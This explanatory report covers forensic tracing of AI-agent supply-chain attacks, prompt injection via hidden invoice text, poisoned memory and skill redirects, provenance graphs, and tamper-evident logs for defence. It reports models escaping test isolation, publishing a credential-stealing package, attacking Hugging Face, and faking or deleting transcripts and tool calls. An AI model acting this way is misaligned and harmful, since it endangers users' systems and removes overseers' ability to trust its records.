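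The skill contained no malicious code. Hoppe (2026) examined the file in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* and found ordinary-looking setup steps. The agent was to treat an online documentation page as the authority on installing Stitch's software kit, install the kit if it was missing, and spare the user the technical details. The link led to a domain AIR controlled. During the review, it took visitors to Google's genuine documentation. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script.

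As with a compromised library, the skill's own hash would have stayed the same. An investigator needs the text of the page as it was when the agent read it. A log that keeps full results would contain that text, and the harness could also store a hash of the script. Fetching the page again after the incident is a poor substitute because its owner can restore the harmless version in seconds.

AIR's script only sent the user's email address back to the company, which counted about 26,000 agents this way. The Hacker News points out that the figure comes from AIR alone and that AIR was launching a managed marketplace for skills. There is better evidence for the method than for the figure. Three weeks earlier, the security firm Trail of Bits had got malicious skills past several of the same scanners, and Anthropic's documentation already warned that content at an outside link can change after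 someone has vetted the skill.

Linked content can also become harmful without anyone targeting agents. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the firm Manifold Security found skills whose examples contained placeholder domains that redirected to scams. The redirects were cloaked, meaning they were shown only to some visitors, and Manifold saw them on Macs. An investigator who opened such a link on another system might see nothing wrong. The skill's author would be careless at most, and the domain's owner may never have heard of the skill.

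### Plugin4Shell and the unchecked pin

The usual defence against changes to a plugin's content is to pin the plugin. A reviewer approves one commit, the marketplace stores that commit's 40-character hash, and the agent is meant to install only that commit. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed that four widely used coding agents requested the pinned commit but did not check what they received.

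The flaw arises because Git can interpret a commit hash as a branch name. Git allows almost any branch name, so the owner of a repository can create a branch whose name is the 40-character hash of the approved commit, put different code on it, and make it the default. When the agent asks Git for the hash, Git delivers the branch instead of the commit. The agent installs the branch's code and reports that it successfully installed the pinned commit.

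Google's Gemini CLI had a variant of the same fault. It fetched the right commit but then referred to it as "FETCH_HEAD", Git's label for whatever it fetched last. If the plugin's default branch had that name, Git used the branch instead. GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, so a marketplace could block the first trick by accepting only plugins hosted there. That would not have protected Gemini CLI, because "FETCH_HEAD" doesn't look like a commit hash.

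An attacker needs control of the plugin's repository, either as its author or by taking over an account. AIR says that attackers had already hijacked 925 skills through their repositories. The user need not do anything. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) notes that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin that was already installed.

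AIR told the four vendors in June. Their responses differed considerably, based on the account in *Plugin4Shell* (2026) by Digital Matters, which checked the vendors' own pages in late September.

| Agent | Response | Public trace |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, dated June 16 | The release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 | The list of changes mentions a check on pinned plugins |
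| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | None found |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring the product and will not fix it | Google confirmed this to AIR on August 4 |

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line that checks which commit is in the folder and stops if it differs from the pin.

Because of this flaw, an old log entry that lists a plugin as installed at a certain commit is evidence only of what the affected agent requested. If the plugin folder survives, an investigator can check within minutes whether the agent received the approved commit by hashing the folder's contents and comparing them with that commit. If an automatic update has since replaced the folder, the investigator may be unable to tell.

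The record therefore needs the version of the harness as well as the versions of the extensions. A Claude Code entry from before 2.1.179 deserves less trust than a later one, but Anthropic's release notes gave readers no reason to distinguish between them. An automatic search would not have helped much at first either. Tools that compare a bill of materials with lists of known flaws usually rely on CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers for software vulnerabilities, and Digital Matters found none for Plugin4Shell.

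### Two compromises traced through their versions

The postmark-mcp case from September 2025 is one of the simplest cases of version comparison. Postmark, a service that sends email for companies, offers an MCP server on GitHub. Someone unconnected with Postmark copied that server and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. The first fifteen versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, published on September 17, added one line that blind-copied every email to an outside address.

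A harness log alone would have shown only the recipients the model chose, because the server added the extra address after receiving the call. The email service's delivery record could reveal that address, and comparing the record with the call would show that the server had added it.

The security firm Koi noticed a change in the package's behaviour and compared versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16. A new line in the published code established the cause, because its effect matched what the victims' emails would have shown. Koi reported it on September 25, eight days after the release. Each user could then check a lockfile or cached copy to see whether they had run 1.0.16 or an earlier version. The developer deleted the package from npm, which stopped new downloads but also removed the most convenient copy of the evidence.

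LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface, and a great many AI tools include it. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI. Versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 collected passwords and keys. Identifying the affected tools required tracing their dependencies.

An engineer at FutureSearch installed the second malicious version of LiteLLM without choosing to. The engineer's code editor, Cursor, started an MCP server, and the server's installer fetched the newest LiteLLM as a dependency. That version contained a file that Python runs every time it starts. The file launched another copy of Python, which ran the file again, and the copies multiplied until the computer froze. Without this mistake by the attackers, the theft might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

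The engineer traced the runaway processes to the Python environment, then to LiteLLM, and then to the extra file in the package. FutureSearch published a warning a little over an hour after the upload. The main evidence was that the package contained a startup file that did not belong there and that LiteLLM's GitHub repository had no release matching version 1.82.8. A hash check would have found nothing wrong, because the package's own list of contents included the malicious file with its correct hash.

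That explained the frozen computer, but not how the attackers could publish under LiteLLM's name. The maintainers traced this to Trivy, the scanner from the earlier campaign, which they ran in their build pipeline. A compromised version had exposed their publishing credentials. The full chain ran from an editor to an MCP server, to a library, to a security tool used by the library's developers. The user's lockfile could record the library but not Trivy, which was never part of the package, so tracing the last link depended on the maintainers' own build records.

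### Finding every copy of a bad version

Once investigators know which version caused a harm, they can use the same records to find other computers that have it. They search lockfiles and bills of materials for that version, disks and caches for its hash, and then invocation logs for runs that loaded it. Every computer they find needs attention, even if nobody has noticed a problem there.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) describes a campaign that Zenity Labs uncovered on Skills.sh. Attackers cloned existing skills under similar names and kept the clones harmless while installations accumulated. Later they added instructions to collect cloud passwords, access keys and database logins and send them elsewhere. Microsoft and Vercel, which runs Skills.sh, removed the skills that Zenity identified, but the installed copies stayed on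 users' computers, and Zenity warned that people had to delete them by hand.

Searching by name would be unreliable here because the clones were built to resemble other skills. Searching by hash finds exact copies under any name but misses a copy with even one altered character, so it will often fail against attackers who produce dozens of variants. Investigators can also search for distinctive phrases or for the address that receives the stolen data. They need hashes for every version of each skill, because a copy from the harmless period has a different hash and calls for a different response. Such a copy may have stolen nothing yet but may still turn malicious at its next update.

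Hoppe found AIR's demonstration skill still in a public repository on September 23, three months after AIR had explained how it worked. Developers often reuse skills by copying folders, so more copies may exist in private projects that no marketplace can reach.

Zenity reported more than 1.7 million installations for a single family of skills. That figure doesn't establish how many people used the skills or were harmed. One developer may install a skill on several machines, and an automated test system may reinstall it for every test. Some installations may predate the malicious change. Even after that change, the agent had to activate the skill, follow its instructions and find something worth stealing before any theft could occur.

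LiteLLM's two malicious versions ran their code under different conditions. In 1.82.7, the malicious code ran only when a program loaded one particular part of the library, so a computer could have that version installed and lose nothing. In 1.82.8, it ran whenever Python started. Two companies with the same number of downloads could therefore have had quite different losses.

| Published figure | What it counts | Distance from a count of victims |
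|---|---|---|
| More than 1.7 million (Zenity) | Installations of one skill family | Includes repeat installations, and perhaps harmless versions |
| About 300 organisations (Koi, for postmark-mcp) | 1,500 weekly downloads, with an assumed 20% in active use | Depends on the 20%, which Koi did not measure |
| About 26,000 agents (AIR) | Agents that ran the script and reported back | Counts actual runs, but AIR is the only source |
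| 15 systems (Anthropic) | Computers that downloaded and ran a malicious package | Close to a count of victims |

The last row comes from an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, which Trent summarises. During a security test, the model Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet and, believing it was still in a simulation, published a package that stole credentials. The package was on PyPI for about an hour.

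Download counts can also be too low. A company may download a package once into an internal store and install it on a thousand machines from there, and copying a skill's folder isn't counted at all. Subtracting the security scanners that fetch every new package can also leave out affected systems. One of the 15 systems in Anthropic's incident was a security company's scanner that ran the package, and the model used credentials from the scanner to get into other systems.

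## Tracing harm backwards through a provenance graph

The engineer who found the malicious LiteLLM release traced a frozen computer back to runaway processes, and then to the file that had started them. A provenance graph makes this kind of search systematic. It records items and events, and links each one to whatever it used, produced or started. An investigator starts at the harm and follows the links back in time.

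### Items, events and links

The basic vocabulary comes from W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a general standard for describing where things come from. It calls items entities and events activities.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A thing with some fixed features | An invoice, or one version of a library |
| Activity | Something that happens over a period of time | One run of a script |
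| Usage | An activity begins to use an entity | The script reads the invoice |
| Generation | An activity finishes producing an entity | The script produces the invoice's text |
| Derivation | One entity results from changing or building on another | A summary comes from the invoice's text |

The standard's third basic type is the "agent", a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility. This is a much broader category than AI agents.

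Because an entity has fixed features, the versions of a library before and after an update are two entities. An entity cannot affect an activity before the activity begins to use it, so a change made to a file at 10:05 cannot have affected a script that read the file at 10:02.

Derivation is the hardest link to record. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The artist used the paint and produced a painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. Usage followed by generation is necessary for derivation but not sufficient. The standard leaves open how to establish whether an output derives from a given input, and with language models this gap becomes the main obstacle to attribution.

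### The backward trace

The method comes from the investigation of computer break-ins. King and Chen, in *Backtracking Intrusions*, work they first published in 2003 and expanded in 2005, describe a program called BackTracker. It recorded how processes on a Linux computer affected files and one another. After a break-in, an administrator gave it one sign of trouble, such as an altered file, and it reconstructed the events that could have led there:

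1. Put the sign of trouble in the graph, with the earliest time at which it is known to be bad. This time is its threshold, and only earlier events can matter to it.
2. Read the log backwards, from the latest event to the earliest.
3. For each event, check whether it affected an item already in the graph before that item's threshold. If it did not, skip it.
4. If it did, add the source of the effect to the graph, with the time of the event as its threshold.

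Some events, such as two processes sharing memory, last for a while. Suppose a process P affects an item O from time *x* to time *y*, and O's threshold is *t*. The trace includes P if *x* < *t*, and P's threshold is the smaller of *t* and *y*. Nothing that happened to P after that time could have affected O before *t* through this event.

A forward trace follows the links in the other direction. It starts from an item known to be bad and finds everything the item could have affected later, which shows how far the damage may have spread.

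King and Chen tested BackTracker on a computer they had left open to attackers. In one attack, they noticed that someone had modified the login program. The log for that day held 1,204,166 events. The backward trace reduced these to 9,825, and filters then cut those to 28, few enough to draw on one page. On a demanding workload, the logging slowed the computer by 9% and produced 1.2 gigabytes of data a day.

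One filter removed the file where the command line stores its history. Every new session reads that file and usually writes to it at the end, so each session appears to depend on all the earlier ones. Removing such a file eliminates a lot of noise but can also break a real chain, so the filters need care.

Another filter hid files that processes had read but not written during the period under study. King and Chen considered it safe because an attacker had not changed those files during that period, and they advised looking further back if the first trace explained too little. But the filter would hide a compromised library that someone had installed a week before the period began. In an agent investigation, it seems wiser to leave installed code visible, because installation introduces much of the danger.

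A link in the graph shows only that one thing could have affected another. King and Chen distinguish affecting an object from controlling it. Writing a program file gives an attacker much control over whatever runs it later, whereas creating a new filename in a shared folder gives very little, even though it can affect any program that lists the folder. BackTracker mostly followed events that give an attacker more control. According to *Minos* (2026), later methods deal with the many weak links by giving links different weights, compressing the graph or looking for statistically unusual events.

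### A compromised library in a PDF skill

An invented case shows the trace at work. An agent summarises supplier invoices with a PDF skill, and a security alert later reveals that the company's customer list went to an unknown internet address. The invocation log has one relevant entry, which shows that the harness ran the skill's script on an invoice and got text back. The operating system's records of processes, files and connections hold much more. The trace starts from the unknown address, which had the list by time 12, and reads the events in this order:

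| Time | Recorded event | What the trace does |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | The script's process returns the invoice's text to the harness | Skips it, because the harness is not in the graph |
| 10 | The process sends data to the unknown address | Adds the process |
| 9 | A backup program reads the customer list | Skips it, because the backup program is not in the graph |
| 8 | The process reads the customer list | Adds the list |
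| 7 | The process reads the invoice | Adds the invoice |
| 6 | The process loads a PDF library | Adds the library |
| 5 | The process reads the skill's script file | Adds the script file |
| 4 | The harness starts the process | Adds the harness |
| 3 | A spreadsheet program saves the customer list | Adds the spreadsheet program |
| 2 | An installer writes the library to disk | Adds the installer |
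| 1 | The installer downloads the library from a package registry | Adds the registry |

The harness joins the graph with a time threshold of 4, so the text it received at time 11 came too late to have contributed to the theft. The backup program read the stolen file but never joins the graph, because nothing it did could have reached the unknown address.

The trace shows that the process read the customer list, which isn't needed to extract text from an invoice. This behaviour could plausibly have come from the script file, the library, or an invoice built to exploit a flaw in the software that opens it. The system's records don't show which. As King and Chen point out, logging at this level treats a running program as a single object, so it does not reveal which part of the program opened the connection.

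The investigator has to open the files. The script's hash matches the version the company reviewed, and its code does not use the network. The library's hash matches a release from two days before the theft, and new lines in that release search for customer data and send it out. A rerun with the previous release could confirm that the library was the cause.

The events at times 1 and 2 show where the library came from and when it arrived. A forward trace from time 2 finds every other process that loaded the library. That trace also reaches the harness at time 11, because the compromised process supplied the text that the model read next. The investigator should therefore check that text for planted instructions.

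### When the invoice gives the instructions

Now suppose the library is harmless. The agent is processing three invoices, and one contains a note in tiny white type with an instruction to email the customer list to an auditor before payment. The script extracts the note with the rest of the text. The model reads the note, opens the customer list with its file tool and sends it with its email tool.

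An operating-system trace of this case leads back from the mail server to the harness and is of little use after that. The harness is one process, and it has read every file in the session. A more detailed graph can treat each piece of the context as a separate item. The trace then runs from the email to the model's request, and from the request to everything the model had in front of it:

- the user's request and the standing instructions
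- the descriptions of the email and file tools
- the PDF skill's SKILL.md
- the text of all three invoices
- the customer list

The time thresholds remove none of these, because all of them were in the context before the model wrote its request. Any of them may have influenced the request but, as with the unused paint, the log shows only what the model was given, not which parts it used.

In a long session the list could run to hundreds of items. It would include the invoice that caused the harm, but it would be the same list if the cause had instead been a badly worded request or a mistake by the model. A complete and accurate backward trace can therefore fail to distinguish an attack from an accident.

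### Matching values

The simplest way to shorten the list is to search the context for the values in the harmful call. If the auditor's address appears only in one invoice, that invoice is the most likely source.

Some of the values an agent uses matter more than others. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent paying a bill. The amount may come from the invoice, but the user must authorize the recipient. An investigator would therefore first check where the recipient came from.

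Matching fails if the model rewrites a value, for example by converting a name into an address. It can also point to the wrong item. Suppose an attacker had slipped a false contact into the company's records, and the hidden note in the invoice had read "send the list to the contact on file". The instruction would come from the invoice and the address from the records, but a search for the address would find only the records.

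### Labels that travel with data

Another approach labels each piece of data when it arrives and updates the label whenever the agent uses the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft system that works this way. One part of the label records whether the data came from a trusted source (integrity), and the other records who may read it (confidentiality).

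A label can also be a set of people. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that combines them. When the labels list possible authors, the system instead takes the union of the two sets, because anyone who could have written either document may have contributed to the combined text.

A language model complicates this because nobody can follow a value through it step by step. In the basic design, the model's response takes the combined label of everything in its context. Costa and colleagues call this rule sound but say it may be overly conservative. In the invoice case, it would mark both the malicious email and an honest summary of the invoices as untrusted. If the labels named possible authors, the email's label would list the user, the skill's author and all three suppliers, which is the same list the investigator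 already had from the trace.

Fides keeps labels narrower by limiting what the model reads. When a tool returns data that would make the context less trusted, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then call a tool to forward three emails to a colleague without reading them. If the task requires a summary, a second model with no tools reads the emails and puts its summary in another variable.

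This arrangement helps with attribution as well as defence. If the harness had kept the invoice text in a variable, an investigator could rule out the hidden note as the reason the main model chose to send an email, though the note could still have corrupted the summary. Fides can also force the second model's answer into a fixed form. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, so a planted instruction can convey very little through it.

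CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates the two jobs more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's main model writes the whole plan as a short program from the user's request. A second model without tools extracts values from outside text, and an interpreter runs the program. Each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers. A hidden note can change a value, such as the address for an email already in the plan, but it cannot send new instructions to the main model. An investigator who finds a wrong address can trace it through the program to the text it came from. The labels can still be too broad. In CaMeLoT, an extension that checks the plan before it runs, a value built from several inputs takes the least trusted label among them, regardless of which input mattered.

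Labels can also be wrong from the start. Fides assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. In Microsoft's invoice case, the malicious instruction arrived in an altered tool description, so a system with that assumption would have labelled the attack as trusted. The labels also track only direct movements of data. Costa and colleagues note that the labels do not prevent someone from inferring information from the order in which the agent calls its tools. An investigator can likewise miss an influence that changed which action the agent took but left no text in the result.

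### Asking the model where a value came from

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) builds a provenance graph from the model's own record of where each tool argument came from. The system adds fields to each tool, where the model must record the source of every argument and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The system removes these fields before the tool runs.

The system then checks the model's answers against the text. If the model attributes an address to the user, but the address appears word for word in an outside email, the system detects the mismatch. This works well for exact copies. A value that the model derived or reworded may not match any text, which leaves little evidence for the attribution. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that the model's reports are not always reliable and that an attacker can influence them.

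The system uses the graph to decide whether to block a call. A classifier handles most calls, a list of known values settles some of the rest, and a second language model judges the remainder. On a collection of 5,380 recorded runs, the main version blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs. When trained on that collection and tested on tasks from two older benchmarks, it blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs. CaMeL, which controls data most tightly, blocked 99.3% of attacks on the older tasks but had a utility rate of only 31.0%.

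These figures do not measure how accurate the declared sources are, because a system can block the right call for the wrong reason. Even accurate sources would not expose every fraud. Sequeira and Iqbal describe a fake invoice that looks just like a real one but has the attacker's account number. The user asks the agent to pay the invoice, and the agent copies the number. Every link in the graph would be correct, and only someone who knew the supplier's real account number would see the problem.

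### Joining system events to the model's requests

The library case depended on system records and the invoice case on the context. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that collects both from outside the harness.

AgentSight uses eBPF, a feature that lets small, safety-checked programs run inside the core of the Linux operating system. One such program reads the traffic between the agent and its model at the point where the computer encrypts or decrypts it. Another records new processes, opened files and network connections. The tool then links the model's responses to the system events in three ways:

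- **Process lineage:** it follows every process that the agent started, and every process those started in turn.
- **Time:** it looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response.
- **Arguments:** it looks for filenames, web addresses or commands that appear in both the response and the event.

The tool addresses what Zheng and colleagues call the semantic gap, the difference between what a system does and what the agent was trying to achieve. At the operating-system level, an agent saving a data-analysis script looks the same as one saving a malicious program.

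In the library case, an investigator could use AgentSight's records to compare the model's request to extract invoice text with the script's reading of the customer list, and the mismatch would be the clue. In the invoice case, the model did ask for the email, so its request would match the action. The investigator would have to notice that the user never asked for the email.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on a coding agent asked to build a program. The project's instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent read a file of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37. A second language model then flagged the agent's actions in the merged events as inconsistent with its stated goal. Across three ordinary coding tasks, the monitoring slowed the agent by an average of 2.9%.

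That was only one planted attack, so it cannot show how often the tool misses attacks or raises false alarms. The researchers write that the three signals together "definitively establish causal relationships", but this claim is too strong. Two events within half a second of each other may be unrelated, and a library that waits a minute before sending data would fall outside the time window. Process lineage could still trace the delayed theft, unless the library had an unrelated system service carry it out. The tool also cannot follow data into an MCP server on another company's computer.

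### Agent-BOM and its four scenarios

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a graph called Agent-BOM that combines a bill of materials with a record of what the agent did. Its static layer holds what is available to the agent, such as models, standing instructions, tools, skills, code and long-term memory. Its runtime layer holds what arises during a task, including outside inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and results. Links between the two layers show, for example, that a particular decision selected a particular skill. Items and links also carry security details, such as how far to trust a source and whether a user confirmed an action.

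An audit has four steps. The researchers' scenario with a malicious weather skill shows how they fit together:

1. **Locate the entry.** The audit finds a suspicious item. Here it is the skill, whose code reads private files although its description mentions only weather.
2. **Trace back.** The audit looks for the origin of the problem. An ordinary question about the weather had led the agent to trust and use the skill.
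3. **Trace forward.** The audit checks for real consequences. The skill's program read private settings and sent them to an outside address.
4. **Judge.** The audit compares the path with a written rule. For a supply-chain attack, the rule requires an untrusted component that the agent loaded, selected and allowed to affect what happened.

The forward trace prevents an audit from attributing harm to a component merely because it was present. A malicious skill that was on the disk but never used would meet only the first part of the rule.

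Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote rules for ten OWASP risk categories and reproduced four attacks that together cover all ten. They used OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands, send email and work with other agents.

| Scenario | How it began | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory | An attacker disguised a deletion command as a maintenance rule, and the agent saved it | In a later session the agent ran the command and deleted its workspace |
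| Malicious skill | The researchers installed the weather skill and altered the agent's memory so that it would run at the start of a session | The skill sent private data to an outside address |
| Hijacked team | An attacker altered a message between agents | One agent took on the wrong role and passed the error to another |
| Abuse of trust | A malicious agent told another to send emails without asking the user | The second agent saved this as a user preference and later acted on it |

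In all four scenarios, the audit reconstructed the path from the first bad input to the harm. This shows that the graph can represent quite different attacks, including one that spans two sessions, and that the rules can find them when the necessary records exist.

The four successes do not establish an error rate. The researchers chose the attacks, knew the answers and added their own recording points to OpenClaw. Even if the four had been a random sample of attacks, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of just under 50%. The scenarios also included no components that looked suspicious but were harmless. A harder test would include harmless runs with a suspicious skill installed, and runs in which the model made its own mistake, to check whether the audit avoids blaming a component when none is at fault.

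The method depends on complete and accurate records. Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with the recording system, and warn that missing records can lead to partial paths or unclear verdicts. Agent-BOM also leaves out low-level system events to keep the graph manageable, so someone investigating the compromised PDF library would still need the original process and network records.

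### Influence and support

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording what agents do and what their conclusions rest on. It distinguishes influence from support. An item *influences* an action if it helped bring the action about, and *supports* the action if its content gives a good reason for it. The hidden note influenced the email but did not support it, because a supplier has no authority to request the customer list.

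The survey builds on W3C's standard and defines nine types of link in four families. The invoice case has an example of each family.

| Family | Types of link | How to establish it | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Use, generate, update | Usually from the log | The harness used the invoice's text to build the context |
| Content | Derive | Show that one item is a transformed version of another | The recipient's address came from the invoice |
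| Cause | Trigger, depend on | Usually by testing what happens without the item | The hidden note led the model to send the email |
| Meaning | Support, contradict, invalidate | Compare what the two items say | The user's request gave no reason to send the list |

Order in time is deliberately left out of the table, so an event that comes just before another is linked to it only if there is some further reason.

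A link's weight also depends on its origin, much as it depends on the grade of evidence in Gao's system. Software can record a link as it happens, a person or a model can infer it afterwards, or the agent can declare it by citing a source or explaining its reasoning. Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on something it never mentions. In the invoice case, the log can prove that the note entered the context, but it remains an inference that the note caused the email, even if the model gives the note as its reason. Drawing both links the same way in the graph will make the inference look like a recorded fact.

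Investigators also lack a good measure of how reliable a full trace is. The survey catalogues 26 benchmarks and datasets, and none tests the complete chain. Some test whether a source supports a claim, others whether a tool call is safe or which step caused a failure. Wang and colleagues collected these by following citations from fifteen starting works, and they caution that a suitable test may exist outside their collection. The benchmarks they found can't be used to calculate how often a trace from a harm reaches the right component.

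## Showing that a log is unaltered and complete

An investigator can follow every link in a provenance graph correctly and still reach the wrong component if someone has edited the log or if an action was never recorded in it.

AI agents have tried to alter records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) summarises an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped isolation during internal security tests and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators documented the agents' attempts to fake, edit or delete parts of the transcripts, and a few demonstrations of faked tool calls succeeded.

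An investigator needs to check that a log has integrity, meaning its entries have not changed since the harness wrote them, and that it is complete, meaning every relevant event has an entry. The usual cryptographic tools test only integrity.

### A chain of three entries

A hash chain exposes edits by making each entry's hash depend on the one before it:

h_i = SHA-256(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the text of entry i, and ‖ means that the program joins the two pieces before hashing them. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. The hashes in this example are invented and have four characters, whereas real ones have 64.

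| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:01, read contract.pdf | 0000 | 7a1c |
| 2 | 10:02, email the summary to a newspaper | 7a1c | c417 |
| 3 | 10:03, tell the user "sent" | c417 | 2fd6 |

Suppose someone tries to hide the email to the newspaper by changing the recipient in entry 2 to a colleague. What a verifier finds depends on how much of the rest of the log that person also rewrites.

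| What the person rewrites | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| The text of entry 2 | Entry 2 fails, because its text now gives 5e90 and its stored hash is c417 |
| The text and hash of entry 2 | Entry 2 passes, but entry 3 fails because it still refers to c417 |
| The text and hash of entry 2, and both hashes in entry 3 | Every entry passes, and the chain now ends in 08bb |

SHA-256 uses no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can recompute the rest of the chain after an edit. The only evidence left is that the chain used to end in 2fd6. If an outside party had stored a checkpoint, in this case "entry 3, 2fd6", before the edit, comparing it with the new chain would expose the rewrite. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) describes a gateway that authorises agents' tool calls and keeps its own hash chain, and warns that only an outside checkpoint can reveal a rewrite of the whole table.

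A checkpoint also reveals missing entries at the end. Without one, someone could delete entry 3 and leave a perfectly valid chain of two.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested these weaknesses on a log of 10,000 events by editing or deleting events at ten positions without recomputing the later hashes. The chain detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only changes to the final event. It detected none of the forks, in which an operator keeps two histories with the same beginning and shows them to different people. Each history is valid by itself, so a verifier needs an outside checkpoint to tell which came first.

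### Signatures, public logs and blockchains

A digital signature shows which key-holder vouched for a log entry. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. However, someone who controls the machine that holds the private key can still rewrite the entry and sign the new version.

Some systems save time by using one secret key for both signing and checking. Kodathala's gateway does this for user messages and receipts. The gateway could therefore forge a user's message, so its records can convince the operator but not an outsider who distrusts the operator.

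Other methods place a hash with an outside party:

| Method | What it adds | Whom or what a verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | A signed statement that the hash existed by a certain time | The authority |
| Transparency log | A public list to which the log's operator can only add | The log's operator and any witnesses |
| Blockchain | A public copy that no single party controls | The blockchain's continued operation and fixed history |

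*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a transparency log. Independent witnesses also sign the log's current state, which makes it hard for the operator to replace old entries unnoticed. The log timestamps each record on arrival using its own clock, so an attacker who steals a signing key can put any date on a forged record but cannot change when the log received it.

A blockchain is most useful when two organisations in a dispute haven't already agreed on whom to trust. For example, one firm's agent may delegate a task to another firm's agent, and each firm may later accuse the other of altering its log. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They say a transparency log or timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler for firms that have already agreed on an auditor.

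The recorder collects events into batches and combines each batch's hashes in a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. It links that hash to the previous batch's and publishes the resulting 32 bytes, rather than publishing each event separately. To prove that one event belongs to a batch of 100, an operator needs to supply only seven other hashes, and the contents of the other events can stay private.

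Larger batches cost less but leave recent events unprotected for longer. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much computation each publication used on a test network and estimated these prices for 100,000 events, arriving at one per second:

| Events per batch | Longest wait for protection | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
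| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

These prices depend on the assumed network fees and the value of Ethereum's currency. Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Closing a batch and signing its transaction took about 30 milliseconds, though a live system could do this in the background. Most of the test events were synthetic, but a replay of 38 real events from a coding agent showed a similar pattern.

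At these prices, cost is a weak excuse for having no outside checkpoint. Brömme explains that a checkpoint shows that a record existed by a certain time and has not changed since. It doesn't show that the record was true when the harness wrote it. It also may not show the order of events, because network delays and fees can affect which hash reaches the blockchain first. To establish the order, an investigator needs sequence numbers inside the record itself.

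The operator also has to keep the original events. If they disappear, the published hash proves only that some record once existed.

### Entries that never reached the log

A log can lose entries without any attack. Suppose an agent gets permission to refund $450 and does so, but the database holding the record then crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. After the restart, the chain is shorter but still valid, and it no longer shows who authorised the refund.

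Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, reproduced this failure in a service that decides whether each tool call may run. For this test, Shaw set the database to confirm each record before writing it to disk. Over five crashes, the service lost its records of seven decisions it had already sent to clients, but every chain still passed verification.

In its normal design, the service saves a record of each decision to disk before it returns the decision. If it cannot save the record, it returns no decision. The client then either refuses the call or, for roles with looser settings, runs it and stores a marker on its own disk to show that a decision is missing. Shaw ran 70 tests with 155,946 requests, covering 13 kinds of fault and a fault-free control. Every decision that reached a client had exactly one record.

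Saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. One customer's chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions per second before delays became too long. All the measurements come from one laptop, so they are a poor guide to speed on other machines.

A record that the service allowed a call doesn't prove that the call ran, so an investigator who relies on the record alone could blame a component for something that never happened. In 287 cases, the service recorded a decision but the client received no answer. Another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline, by which time a strict client would already have refused the call.

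Shaw's tests also assume that the operator is honest and that every call goes through the service. If an agent acts by another route, the action will be missing from the log even if the chain is intact.

### Why an agent's own log cannot clear it

Zhao proves that this problem has no technical fix within the log itself. Take the claim that every external email with an attachment had a valid grant, and consider two possible histories:

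| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails with a grant | A and B | A and B |
| Emails without a grant | None | C |
| Emails in the agent's log | A and B | A and B |
| Is the claim true? | Yes | No |

The agent left email C out of its log, so the two logs are identical. A decision rule that uses only the log must therefore give the same verdict for both histories. Clearing the agent would be wrong for history 2, and finding a violation would be wrong for history 1. A sound rule never gives a false verdict, so it can only return "undecidable".

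Better cryptography would not help distinguish the two histories. Email C never entered the log, so the entries, their signatures and any checkpoints can be the same in both.

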